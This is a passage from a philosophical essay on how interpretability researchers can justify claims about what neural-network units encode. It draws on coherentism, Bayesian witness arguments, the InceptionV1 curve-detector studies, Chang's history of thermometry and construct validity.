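Franklin's reply carries over well to one half of the problem, showing that a method is unreliable. Researchers can do this without getting caught in Collins's circle. Weber found coincidences where there could not have been any, and Li and colleagues' reader reported facts that the target had never learned. In both cases, others could see that something was wrong without first knowing the truth about gravitational waves or about what the target's activations encode.

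It is harder to show that a method is reliable than that it is unreliable. Several of Franklin's arguments worked by exposing mistakes, and a method that passes such tests may still have mistakes that nobody has thought to look for. Physicists could also predict a good deal about how a gravitational wave should affect a metal bar, but there is no comparably settled theory of what an activation does when it represents bread.

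### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen objected in 2002 that, under reliabilism and views such as Pryor's, a method might seem able to prove its own reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this problem of easy knowledge has two forms.

In the first case, someone sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. If it is red, it is not a white table under red lights, so the person can apparently rule out misleading red light without checking the lamps. A researcher with the inherited script could reason in the same way. According to the script, unit 12 encodes curves. If it does, it does not instead encode "one object on a plain background", so she can dismiss that interpretation, although it fits the six photographs better and she has not tested it.

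The second form concerns a method's record. A person looks at a series of objects, believes what they seem to see, notes each time that things were as they seemed, and concludes that their eyes are reliable. The researcher could likewise run her script on a hundred units, accept every label, and note that the script was right about all hundred. If the script is in fact reliable, a simple reliabilist apparently has to accept that this record justifies her in calling it reliable. That looks wrong, because a script that printed labels at random would have got the same perfect score.

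Some philosophers, including Pryor, Peter Markie and Bergmann, defend arguments of this kind. They agree that such an argument is useless against someone who already doubts the source, but think it can justify a person who has no doubts. Cohen and others find it just as unconvincing for that person. Even if this defence succeeds, it doesn't help interpretability researchers, because they already have well-founded doubts.

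Some checks in serious studies are closer to self-certification than they may seem, though none is as crude as that of the researcher with the script. The model that recovers activations from explanations is trained together with the model that writes them, so the two agree partly because of that training. Many studies also use one language model to grade another's answers. Grading is a different task from reading activations, and people can check it. In the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand for mentions of testing and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time. This supports the grader's reading of the explanations, but doesn't show that the explanations are true.

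A test on a compiled network avoids the circle because the right answer comes from the program and doesn't depend on the labelling method. If the inherited script did well on a hundred such networks, the researcher would have evidence that it is reliable on networks of that kind. To extend this to unit 12, she would need a reason to think that an ordinary classifier is like a compiled network in the ways that affect the script's reliability. That reason would have to come from her other beliefs about the classifier, not from the script's own labels, and some of those beliefs are encoding claims.

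## Mutual support among interpretive claims

Researchers often defend one encoding claim by citing others. For example, a unit is more likely to detect curves if the units that feed into it detect short lines and the units it feeds into detect circles. But the claims about those other units may depend partly on the claim about curves, and foundationalists hold that a circle of reasons justifies nothing. Coherentists think that mutual support can justify all the claims.

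### BonJour's coherentism

Laurence BonJour defended a view of this kind in 1985, before he became a foundationalist. Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, explains how the view answers the regress argument. BonJour held that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, which is justified if it is coherent enough. A single belief is justified only in a secondary sense, by belonging to such a system, so the regress never starts.

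According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, BonJour applied this view only to empirical beliefs and thought that justification required more than coherence. His theory was also about justification, not truth. If coherence made claims true, "I am a coffee cup" would be true for anyone who also believed that they were in the kitchen cupboard and weighed seven ounces.

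Some coherentists answer the charge of circular reasoning by saying that a large enough circle is harmless. This reply is weak, because a large circle of reasons for an arbitrary claim is as easy to construct as a small one. A better reply compares beliefs to the bricks in an arch, which hold one another up. Anyone who denies that beliefs can support each other in this way has to give a reason rather than assume it.

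BonJour gave five criteria for the coherence of a system of beliefs:

1. It must be logically consistent.
2. It is more coherent the more probabilistically consistent it is. Roughly, it should not contain a belief together with the belief that the first one is improbable.
3. It is more coherent the more inferential connections there are between its beliefs, and the stronger they are.
4. It is less coherent if it divides into groups of beliefs with few connections between them.
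5. It is less coherent if it contains unexplained anomalies.

BonJour says little about how to weigh these criteria against each other. The third seems to favour large systems, since more beliefs allow more connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs. This correction would matter for a project that labels thousands of units, because each new label adds possible connections whether or not it is accurate.

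To gain justification from a coherent system, a belief also has to contribute to the system's coherence, not just belong to it. A careless label for one unit is no better justified for appearing in the same catalogue as a hundred careful ones.

### The system of claims about curve detectors

The curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 are a good test of this theory because researchers have studied them from many angles. The table lists the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues gave in 2020, along with each argument's assumptions and what it supports.

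| Evidence | What it assumes | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Images optimised to activate a unit contain curves | People can recognise the curves in these strange images | Curves, not just things that go with them, activate the unit |
| The photographs that activate it most contain curves | People label the photographs correctly, and the collection is varied enough | In practice, strong activation is a sign of a curve |
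| It responds to artificial curves | The drawings resemble natural curves in the ways that matter | It responds to curves of many kinds, and less to lines and corners |
| As a photograph rotates, the next unit takes over | Rotation changes only the orientation of the curve | The units detect one feature at different orientations |
| Its incoming weights form a procedure for detecting curves | Earlier units detect lines and simpler curves | This is how the unit detects curves, and it has no obvious second role |
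| Later units for circles and spirals use it | Those units do detect circles and spirals | The network uses the unit's output as information about curves |
| Weights set by hand reproduce its behaviour | The reading of the earlier units is right | The proposed procedure is enough to produce the behaviour |

The last three arguments, unlike the first four, depend on assumptions about what other units encode. Researchers can separately support the claim that an earlier unit detects lines, for example by showing it drawings of lines. The claims about lines, curves and circles can then strengthen one another without any of them depending entirely on the rest.

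In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) separated four claims that people might mean by saying that certain units detect curves. The claims are that the units respond to curves themselves rather than to something correlated with them (causality), that they respond to many kinds of curve (generality), that they have no other important role (purity), and that together they cover every orientation (family). Different evidence bears on each claim. For instance, responses to artificial curves are the best evidence for generality, but no finite set of such curves could establish purity.

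The system does well on BonJour's criteria. Its main claims are consistent and have many inferential connections. It also connects to the rest of what researchers believe about the network, since it runs from contrast and line detectors in early layers to detectors for complex shapes in later ones. Units with several unrelated meanings would make such connections harder to draw. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are effectively 25 connections to consider.

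Findings from other networks may add to the system of claims. Olah and colleagues found similar units in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, though they called their evidence for shared features anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar circuit in a vision transformer, whose design is very different. Colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and lines and curves combine into a more complex curve detector. This similarity makes it less likely that the InceptionV1 circuit was an accident of one design, although the interpretation of each part still needs its own support.

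The curve detectors also respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that some curved objects have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock's rim, and that the response is a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. No explanation is clearly best. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also change a detector's activation by several standard deviations. Neither anomaly contradicts the claim that the detectors detect curves, but both show that the account of them is incomplete.

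### When the claims conflict

Coherentism also addresses what to do when beliefs conflict. The researcher Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves with the opposite orientation, and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated a unit called 3b:379. The images that activated the unit strongly were nearly all curves. But weak activations were far more common, and many of the images that produced them did not seem to contain a curve.

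The researchers then weighted each activation by its size and frequency to estimate how much different images contribute to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The remaining 45% is hard to reconcile with the claim of purity unless many labels were wrong or the unit often misfired.

Cammarata and colleagues think that both happened. They made pictures of the parts of each image that had affected the unit, which revealed faint curves that the labelling had missed. Cammarata had also looked at so many curves that he had begun to see afterimages, and he could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. The researchers concluded that in these cases the unit seemed to detect curves better than a person could.

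This is typical coherentist reasoning. Two sources disagreed, and the researchers revised the one whose mistakes they could explain. They may well have been right, but the check was not fully independent. They made the pictures by working backwards through the units that feed into 3b:379, many of which they already took to be line and curve detectors. If those units tend to produce curved strokes, the pictures could show a curve that is barely in the image.

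The artificial stimuli avoid this problem because the researchers drew the curves themselves and so know they are there. Some drawn curves activated units up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. Drawn angles activated them less, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. These results support causality and generality without relying on Cammarata's labels or on any claim about earlier units. They provide less support for purity, since the units' weak responses to photographs may be caused by features the researchers did not think to draw.

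### Agreeing witnesses

Cammarata and colleagues also give a general argument for trusting their conclusion: "If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big." The philosopher C. I. Lewis, who held that an endless chain of probabilities must shrink to zero, made a similar argument in 1946.

Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone might do little to confirm it. But a false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several would be very unlikely to choose the same one by chance. He compared this to drawing the only white marble from a large collection several times in a row. The best explanation of the agreement is that the witnesses are telling the truth.

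Lewis thought that agreement between independent witnesses supported their story only if each report had at least a little credibility of its own. BonJour thought that enough agreement would support the story even if no single report had any credibility, which would mean that coherence could create justification from nothing. Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that BonJour was wrong, and Olsson published a more general proof in 2002.

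Let A be the claim, let E1 and E2 be two reports that A is true, and let ¬A mean that A is false. The proof for two reports has two premises.

- **Conditional independence.** Once it is settled whether A is true, one report makes the other no more or less likely: P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A), and P(E2 | E1, ¬A) = P(E2 | ¬A).
- **No individual credibility.** Each report alone leaves the probability of A unchanged: P(A | E1) = P(A), and P(A | E2) = P(A).

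Bayes's theorem gives the odds of A after both reports:

P(A | E1, E2) / P(¬A | E1, E2) = [P(A) / P(¬A)] × [P(E1, E2 | A) / P(E1, E2 | ¬A)]

By conditional independence, the last fraction splits into two:

[P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | ¬A)] × [P(E2 | A) / P(E2 | ¬A)]

A report that leaves the probability of A unchanged must be equally likely whether A is true or false. Both of these fractions therefore equal 1, and the odds stay the same:

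P(A | E1, E2) = P(A)

The marbles make this result seem surprising because two witnesses really are unlikely to tell the same story by chance. But if their reports have no connection with the truth, they are just as unlikely to both tell the true story. Suppose two scripts choose labels at random from a list of a thousand, and both print "curves" for unit 12. This coincidence is equally unlikely whatever the unit encodes.

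If each report has some credibility, and the reports are conditionally independent, two of them support the claim more strongly than one. Coherence can therefore increase justification but not create it, as weak foundationalism holds. The curve detectors seem to meet Lewis's condition, since the drawn curves are good evidence even without the other six arguments. But if nobody had any reason to trust the individual labels in a catalogue of units, their fitting together would not justify them.

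### Doubts about the premises

Huemer has since changed his mind about his 1997 argument. In 2011 he proposed different versions of both premises. He now thinks that independence requires the second report to be more likely, given the first, if A is true than if it is false:

P(E2 | E1, A) > P(E2 | E1, ¬A)

He also thinks that a report lacks credibility of its own if it leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not agree:

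P(A | E1, ¬E2) = P(A)

Huemer showed that both conditions could hold while agreement between the reports raised the probability of A. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the new conditions only allow agreement to help, without guaranteeing that it will.

The new conditions also have the awkward consequence that the first report raises the probability of A a little before the second comes in. P(A | E1) is a weighted average of P(A | E1, E2) and P(A | E1, ¬E2). If the first of these is higher than P(A) and the second is equal to it, their average must be higher than P(A). A coherentist could reply that this happens only because the other witness might agree, but the first report is still not worthless in the sense that Olsson's proof requires.

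William Roche defends BonJour in another way. On Roche's reading, BonJour means that a report has no credibility if it makes the claim as likely to be true as false, so that P(A | E1) is 0.5. If the claim's probability was 0.05 before the report, such a report would be strong evidence, and a second independent report of the same quality would raise the probability to 0.95. If that is all BonJour meant, the proof does not refute him, but each of his witnesses was already quite credible individually.

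Ted Poston argues that the proof depends on expressing coherence in terms of probability, and that it does not apply to Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence. On Thagard's theory, we choose which claims to accept so that as many as possible fit with what they explain and as few as possible conflict. But observation reports also have some acceptability of their own, so even if the proof does not apply to the theory, the theory does not show that coherence alone can justify anything.

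### Three methods and a shared assumption

A hypothetical example shows how much agreement between methods can strengthen a claim. Suppose researchers use a probe, a sparse autoencoder and an intervention to test whether some direction encodes curves, and each method gives a positive or negative result. The claim has a prior probability of 0.05. Each method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false.

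The odds start at 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19, and each positive result multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After three independent positive results, the odds are 64 to 19, a probability of about 0.77. If the methods gave positive results equally often whether or not the claim was true, the probability would stay at 0.05.

Now suppose that all three methods depend on a shared assumption. There is a 10% chance, whether or not the claim is true, that the assumption fails and makes all of them say yes. Otherwise they work independently, as before. The probability of three yeses is then:

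- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8³ = 0.561 if the claim is true;
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.107 if it is false.

Three yeses now multiply the odds by only about 5.2, which brings the probability of the claim to about 0.22. The chance that the shared assumption has failed rises from 10% to 77%.

More agreement does not solve the problem, as the next table shows.

| Methods, all saying yes | Probability if they are independent | Probability with a 10% chance of shared failure |
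|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.09 |

Ten positive results with no negatives are weaker evidence for the claim than three. Each working method has a 20% chance of missing a true claim, so ten of them would all give positive results only about 11% of the time, whereas a failed assumption produces ten positive results every time. Eight positive results and two negative ones would be much stronger evidence, raising the claim's probability above 0.99, because in this model the methods never give a negative result when the assumption has failed.

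Real failures will rarely be this simple, but the example suggests that researchers should focus on making shared failure less likely rather than on adding methods. When three methods support the claim, reducing the chance of shared failure from 10% to 1% raises the claim's probability from 0.22 to 0.60. Adding a fourth method that also supports the claim, with the chance of shared failure still at 10%, would lower the probability slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20.

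Many interpretability methods share assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are rarely active and lie along directions. Some versions also rely on the assumption that a feature is not usually important when its activation is small. Linear probes rely on the same assumption about directions. If a network stored a property in some other way, researchers using either method could mistake something correlated with the property for the property itself.

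The arguments from the curve detectors' incoming weights and from hand-set weights depend on the same interpretation of the earlier units, so they are not independent evidence that the network detects curves in the proposed way. The evidence from drawings and the evidence from weights are much closer to being independent, because mislabeling an earlier unit would not make a later unit respond to a drawn curve.

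### More coherent but less probable

Even if coherence increases the probability of claims that already have some credibility, it does not follow that the more coherent of two sets of claims is always more likely to be true. Philosophers have proposed several measures of coherence to test whether it is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were independent. When two reports both state A, the result is 1/P(A), so agreement on an improbable claim counts as more coherent than agreement on a probable one.

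A more coherent pair of reports can be less likely to be true. Without the shared assumption, if two of the methods from the example agree on a claim with a prior probability of 0.05, Shogenji's measure of coherence is 20 and the claim's probability rises to 0.46. If they agree on a vaguer claim with a prior probability of 0.5, the measure is only 2, but the probability rises to 0.94.

The prior probabilities differ in this example, and a defender of coherence might ask for a comparison in which they are the same. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann made one in 2003. They found two sets of three claims, where the first set is more likely to be true than the second if the sources are not very reliable, but less likely if they are more reliable. So whichever set a measure counts as more coherent, that set is less probable than the other at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a related result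 in 2005, in which the prior probabilities can vary. Both results hold even when the sources are independent and individually credible.

Coherence can still be informative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Staffan Angere found that for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Researchers cannot rank two accounts of a network simply by how well their parts fit together, but they can treat incoherence as a warning. If a probe and an intervention give incompatible results about the same unit, at least one of them should be rechecked.

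### The isolation objection

The isolation objection to coherentism is that a system of beliefs might fit together, as a novel can, but have nothing to do with the world. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, which BonJour called "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs.

The claims about InceptionV1 are not isolated in this way, because researchers cannot choose the network's activations. Unit 3b:379 might not have responded to drawn curves, and revising the other claims would not have changed that. But this answer assumes that activation reports are credible for reasons other than coherence, which a pure coherentist cannot accept. If the reports had no credibility of their own, Olsson's proof would apply to them.

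The objection is more serious for claims about what the units represent. To test whether the system of claims depends on curves in particular, we can replace "curve" with another word throughout and see which claims fail. Many of the photographs that most activate 3b:379 show clocks. If every claim about curves became a claim about clock rims, much of the system would still fit together, including the claims about circles. But the unit also responds strongly to a drawn arc, which is not a clock, so observation rules this replacement out.

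"Curve or anything roughly bent" is harder to rule out, for the same reason that "curve or octagon" was for unit 12. Unit 3b:379 responds weakly to some angles. Cammarata and colleagues treat these responses as a natural result of how the unit detects curves, but someone who preferred the wider description could count them as correct detections of bent things.

### Alternative systems

Even a system that includes every available report may have rivals that are just as coherent. If coherence were enough for justification, people who believed incompatible systems could all be justified. An extreme case in interpretability is the small XOR network with tens of thousands of consistent interpretations.

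Rival systems for unit 12 are easy to construct from the six photographs. In one system, unit 12 encodes curves, a later unit detects wheels by combining curves with spokes, and the network misclassified the octagonal tile as curved. In the other, unit 12 encodes single objects on plain backgrounds, the later unit detects single objects with spokes, and the network made no error. Both systems are consistent and have the same connections among their claims. The second does slightly better on BonJour's criteria because it has no anomaly to explain, but one photograph of tangled wire could reverse that.

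The original account of curve detectors now has a rival too. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies a method for finding blocks of several dimensions instead of single directions. One block stays active for curves of every orientation, and the activations within it form a closed loop as the curve turns. On this account, single neurons and the latents of sparse autoencoders give only a "fractured view" of one structure that represents orientation. The block also explains why some curve-detecting neurons repeat their response after half a turn instead of a full one. They respond to a part of the pattern that repeats twice in each turn.

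The two accounts agree that this part of the network represents curves and their orientations. They disagree on whether the vehicle is a family of separate detectors or a single structure that the detectors sample. The evidence for the original account therefore still supports its claims about content, but gives weaker support to the claim that neurons are the right units of description. The new account does better on BonJour's fifth criterion because it explains something the original only recorded. This is a good reason to prefer it, though its method assumes that features come in blocks, just as a sparse autoencoder assumes that they come as directions.

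Some rival interpretations differ only slightly in content. A unit in the next layer, 4a:406, at first seems to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it appears to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which would make it a detector for tilted circles. Cammarata and colleagues prefer this reading because it explains the responses at the other angles. They also admit that deciding between abstract shapes and physical objects in this layer is a judgement call. Coherence can guide that judgement and still leave more than one reasonable answer.

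### The no-miracles argument

Philosophers of science have long used a similar argument to support scientific theories in general. Hilary Putnam said that realism, the view that our best theories are roughly true, "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If electrons did not exist, for example, it would be an astonishing coincidence that theories about them made so many accurate predictions.

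Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to neural networks twice. They first treat the network itself as a kind of theory, because it condenses data into something that accurately predicts new cases. They argue that the network's success would be miraculous if its representations did not correspond at least roughly to things in the world. From this, they conclude that a successful network contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

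Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument a second time, to the researcher's explanation of the network. Suppose this explanation predicts the activations in each layer very well, and the activations meet Harding's three conditions for representation when researchers intervene on them. They argue that it would again be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were not roughly the same as the ur-explanation.

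The first application supports the modest conclusion that a successful network probably contains something to discover. Even this conclusion depends on what the success consists of. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them might do well on ordinary photographs, but it would represent something in the world other than what its labels suggest.

The second application is another form of the witness argument and has the same weaknesses. One is that if true explanations are rare, most explanations that pass a test may be false, the same problem that rare features raised for benchmarks. In the example of three methods, a claim with a prior probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05 would reach only about 0.06 after three independent positive results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a version of the no-miracles argument, by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, that takes this into account,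 but they do not estimate how common true explanations are among those that researchers propose, which the argument requires.

Thousands of interpretations fit the XOR network's neurons and output perfectly, and most of them must be wrong about what each neuron computes, so an interpretation's success is unsurprising even if it is false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a network has a unique ur-explanation, but their argument does not rule out a tie between explanations. Success on tests that few rival interpretations could pass would be much better evidence.

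The no-miracles argument also needs encoding claims as premises. Harding's conditions apply to a particular property, so a researcher who uses them to show that an activation represents curves has already largely justified an encoding claim. The argument can strengthen that claim by adding successful predictions, but the justification cannot begin with it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi qualify their argument by saying that some explanations are less successful when tested layer by layer, and that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak. They give an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic as a good example. That kind of case suits the argument well because the proposed algorithm makes precise predictions that a wrong algorithm would be unlikely to match.

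### Evidence and content

BonJour's coherentism is holistic about evidence, meaning that the justification of one claim depends on many others. Holism about content is a different view, on which what one state represents depends on what other states represent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing coherentism with a related view about concepts, on which nobody can have the concept of assassination without the concepts of killing and death. That view concerns what it takes to have a concept, not when a belief is justified.

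The evidence for two claims can be connected even when the truth of one does not depend on the truth of the other. In a burglary investigation, it may be hard to determine whether the butler was in the kitchen without deciding whether the cook is lying, but where the butler was does not depend on the cook's honesty. In chess, the facts themselves are connected, because whether a piece of carved wood is a king depends on how the players use the other pieces.

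Donald Davidson's theory of radical interpretation is the best-known form of holism about content. He imagined an interpreter trying to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the speaker's sentences mean, and vice versa. So the interpreter has to work out both together, by choosing the interpretation on which the speaker is mostly rational and mostly right. Davidson called this way of choosing the principle of charity. He thought there was nothing more to what a speaker means and believes than what a fully informed interpreter could learn this way.

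In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, as well as in terms of features. An ideal method would log all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. Radical interpretation is an obvious candidate for part of this work, because beliefs and goals explain behaviour only in combination. A system that recommends opening a window may believe it is hot and want the room to be cooler, or believe there is smoke and want to clear it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count Chalmers's project as separate from mechanistic interpretability because it does not aim to give step-by-step causal explanations of behaviour, but they think its results could be useful to mechanistic researchers.

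If Davidson's view applied to networks, an encoding claim would be true partly because it belonged to the best interpretation of the whole network. Coherence with other claims would then help make the claim true, as well as count as evidence for it. This would weaken the isolation objection, although the interpretation would still have to fit the network's activations and behaviour. If two interpretations were equally good, there would be no hidden fact about which was right. But if holism applies only to the evidence for encoding claims and not to their truth, one of the two may be right without researchers knowing which.

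But charity does not obviously give the right results for single units. Interpreting unit 12 as "curve or octagon" makes the network right most often, because the apparent mistake about the tile then counts as a success. An interpreter who did this everywhere could remove almost every error by adding exceptions. Defenders of radical interpretation usually add that the interpreter should also prefer simple or natural contents, which favours "curve". The interpreter then needs a way to decide how much simpler an interpretation must be to justify attributing an extra mistake to the network.

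Curve detectors could represent curves even if holism about content is false. On a view that ties content to causes, a unit could represent curves because curves activate it, whatever the later units represent. The later units would then be evidence about how the network uses the information. On Davidson's view, what the later units represent would help determine whether the earlier unit represents curves. Most of the seven arguments would remain good evidence on either view, but on Davidson's the sixth would describe part of what makes the encoding claim true.

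## Successive correction and practical success

Agreement between witnesses strengthens a story only if each report already has some credibility. In *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993), the philosopher Susan Haack proposed a theory of justification that includes both kinds of support. She called it foundherentism, from "foundationalism" and "coherentism". On this view, experience helps justify beliefs and beliefs help justify one another, but no special class of basic beliefs has to support all the rest.

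### The crossword

Haack compares a person's beliefs to the entries in a partly completed crossword. The clues stand for experience, and the entries that cross a given entry stand for the person's other beliefs. How reasonable it is to write in an answer depends on:

- how well it fits its clue and the entries that cross it;
- how reasonable those other entries are, leaving aside any support they get from this one;
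- how much of the grid the solver has filled in.

The second condition keeps mutual support from becoming a vicious circle. A solver can use one entry to support another only to the extent that the first has independent support.

Suppose that "Bend (5)" and "Shape without corners (6)" cross at their third letters. CURVE and CIRCLE fit, because both have an R there, but TWIST and SPIRAL fit equally well, because both have an I. If the answers to "Bend" and "Pet that purrs (3)" start in the same square, we can settle on CURVE, because the pet clue strongly supports CAT, which also starts with C.

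In the crossword analogy, activation reports from the image classifier InceptionV1 would be the clues, and claims about connected units would be the crossing entries. But a crossword solver already knows English, and so knows what kind of answer each clue calls for. A researcher needs a bridging claim to get from an activation report to an answer, and because the bridging claims are also in doubt, the researcher has to work them out along with the answers.

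Some philosophers, including Peter Tramel, argue that foundherentism is a kind of foundationalism, because it holds that experience gives some beliefs support that does not come from other beliefs. On either classification, a researcher needs some encoding claims that have support of their own and must work out how to justify the rest from them.

### How thermometers came to measure temperature

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) recounts how scientists faced a similar difficulty in measuring temperature. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so scientists infer it from something they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference requires a law that relates the height to the temperature. To test that law, they would need to know the temperature independently, which would take a thermometer they already trusted. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

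Scientists got past it gradually:

1. People began with touch, which distinguishes hot from cold but only roughly.
2. In the seventeenth century, experimenters built thermoscopes, in which air or a liquid expanded when heated. These had no numerical scale. People could trust them at first because they mostly agreed with touch, but thermoscopes then corrected touch. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, while a thermoscope gives one reading.
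3. With thermoscopes, experimenters could look for events that always happened at the same reading. Early suggestions for these fixed points included the melting of butter. Freezing and boiling water did better, but even boiling varied. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, and could then heat it to about 112°C before it boiled. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using the steam above the water, at a standard pressure.
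4. Instrument makers marked the two fixed points and divided the distance between them equally. Thermometers with different liquids now agreed at 0 and 100 but not in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26.
5. De Luc tried to find the best liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. The calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check without a good thermometer. In the 1840s Victor Regnault used a test that needed no such theory. He asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air.
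6. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute temperature in terms of thermodynamics. He and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to measure how far real gases depart from the ideal gas of the theory, then used the results to correct gas thermometers.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists provisionally accept an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then let the new standard correct the old. Those who developed thermometers judged their progress by signs such as greater consistency, greater precision and a wider range of use, and never by comparing a thermometer with a temperature they knew in some other way.

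### Touch, fixed points and agreement in interpretability

Nobody has applied Chang's stages to encoding claims in any detail, but it is possible to look for counterparts.

The network's behaviour is probably the closest thing researchers have to touch when they check what a unit encodes. If a classifier correctly labels thousands of new photographs of bicycles, something in it must distinguish bicycles from other objects, and anyone can see this without reading an activation. Like touch, this evidence is rough. It is also about the whole network, so it doesn't show whether unit 12 has anything to do with bicycles.

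Fixed points are easier to find. Researchers know what each input value stands for, and training assigns a label to each output unit. Compiled networks with known answers built in provide more fixed points, though they may differ from ordinary networks in ways that matter. The hidden layers are the difficult cases, as temperatures between freezing and boiling were for thermometry. But temperatures come in an order, so conflicting readings of 44 and 50 still both place the water between freezing and boiling. No comparable order places "curve" between a pixel and the label "bicycle", so knowing a network's inputs and outputs limits what a hidden unit could encode much less than two fixed points limit a temperature.

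Regnault's test, which checks whether instruments of the same type agree with one another, applies directly to sparse autoencoders. Their latents can fail it, though the subspaces those latents occupy do better. Passing the test would not be enough to justify an instrument's readings, since a hundred identical water thermometers would agree with one another and all read 26 when a mercury thermometer read 50.

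### Techniques with different assumptions

Agreement between different kinds of instrument is harder to explain away. In a 1995 paper on objectivity in experiments, the philosopher Sylvia Culp used this point against Harry Collins's experimenter's regress. She accepted that scientists need theoretical assumptions to interpret any technique's raw data. With only one technique, those assumptions might be producing the result. But if several techniques with different assumptions lead to the same interpretation, no single assumption can account for the agreement. Scientists can therefore escape the regress without finding a theory-free technique.

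Culp had earlier applied this idea to mesosomes, folded membranes that electron microscopes seemed to show inside bacteria. Biologists studied them for years before concluding that chemical preparation of the cells had created them. Culp argued that the evidence against mesosomes came from techniques with more varied assumptions than the evidence for them. Robert Hudson later disputed this history, arguing that biologists had relied on specific reasons for trusting some preparation methods over others, and had not simply looked for agreement between techniques.

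Culp's condition is stricter than Hacking's, because scientists can use the same theory to interpret results from two instruments that work by different physical processes. Probes and sparse autoencoders often fail Culp's condition, because both usually assume that features lie along directions. Nearly every method that attaches a verbal label to a hidden unit also makes a more general assumption, that the unit's content matches some concept people already have. Culp's strategy therefore gives researchers no easy way to test that assumption.

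### Nomological networks

Psychologists have a similar problem with qualities such as intelligence, which they can study only through tests. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed embedding such a quality, which they called a construct, in a "nomological network", a set of laws that link constructs to one another and to observable things. The network must include some links to observations, but a construct gets its meaning from its place in the whole network. To validate a test, psychologists check whether its scores correlate with other measurements as the network predicts.

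Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a nomological network should be built before writing a benchmark to measure a language model's capabilities. For reasoning, he suggests starting with a well-supported theory of human abilities. In that theory, reasoning includes narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and it correlates with other abilities such as working memory. A benchmark with only one kind of task would miss most of this structure. He accepts that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in a language model.

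Denny Borsboom offers a rival account, on which a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models. Interpretability research might one day show that a capability exists inside a model, but so far it has mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Borsboom objects that relations alone can rarely pick out a single psychological construct, which is a form of the worry about alternative systems. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are sparse because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas researchers can easily give a language model many more.

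The *Case Study* in Mechanistic Validity assesses sparse autoencoder latents and builds a small network for the claim that a latent encodes the concept in its label.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The latent is active on inputs that match the label | Circular |
| Amplifying the latent changes the output | Sometimes confirmed |
| The latent's direction favours related words in the output | Sometimes confirmed |
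| The latent is inactive on related inputs that do not match | Rarely tested |
| Autoencoders with different random starts find the same latent | Partly confirmed |
| The latent has one role, not several that tend to occur together | Open |

The first verdict is "circular" because someone usually chose the label by looking at those same inputs. Testing the label on new inputs would remove that problem. The fourth prediction seems the most useful of the six because a good test would separate rival labels. For example, a researcher could check whether a latent labelled "deception" is also active on sarcasm and fiction.

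### Whether repeated correction converges

A network of claims shows which predictions need testing, but not how to revise the claims afterwards. Hu and colleagues propose a procedure that includes revision, with one preliminary principle and five numbered ones. Many of their examples come from neuroscience.

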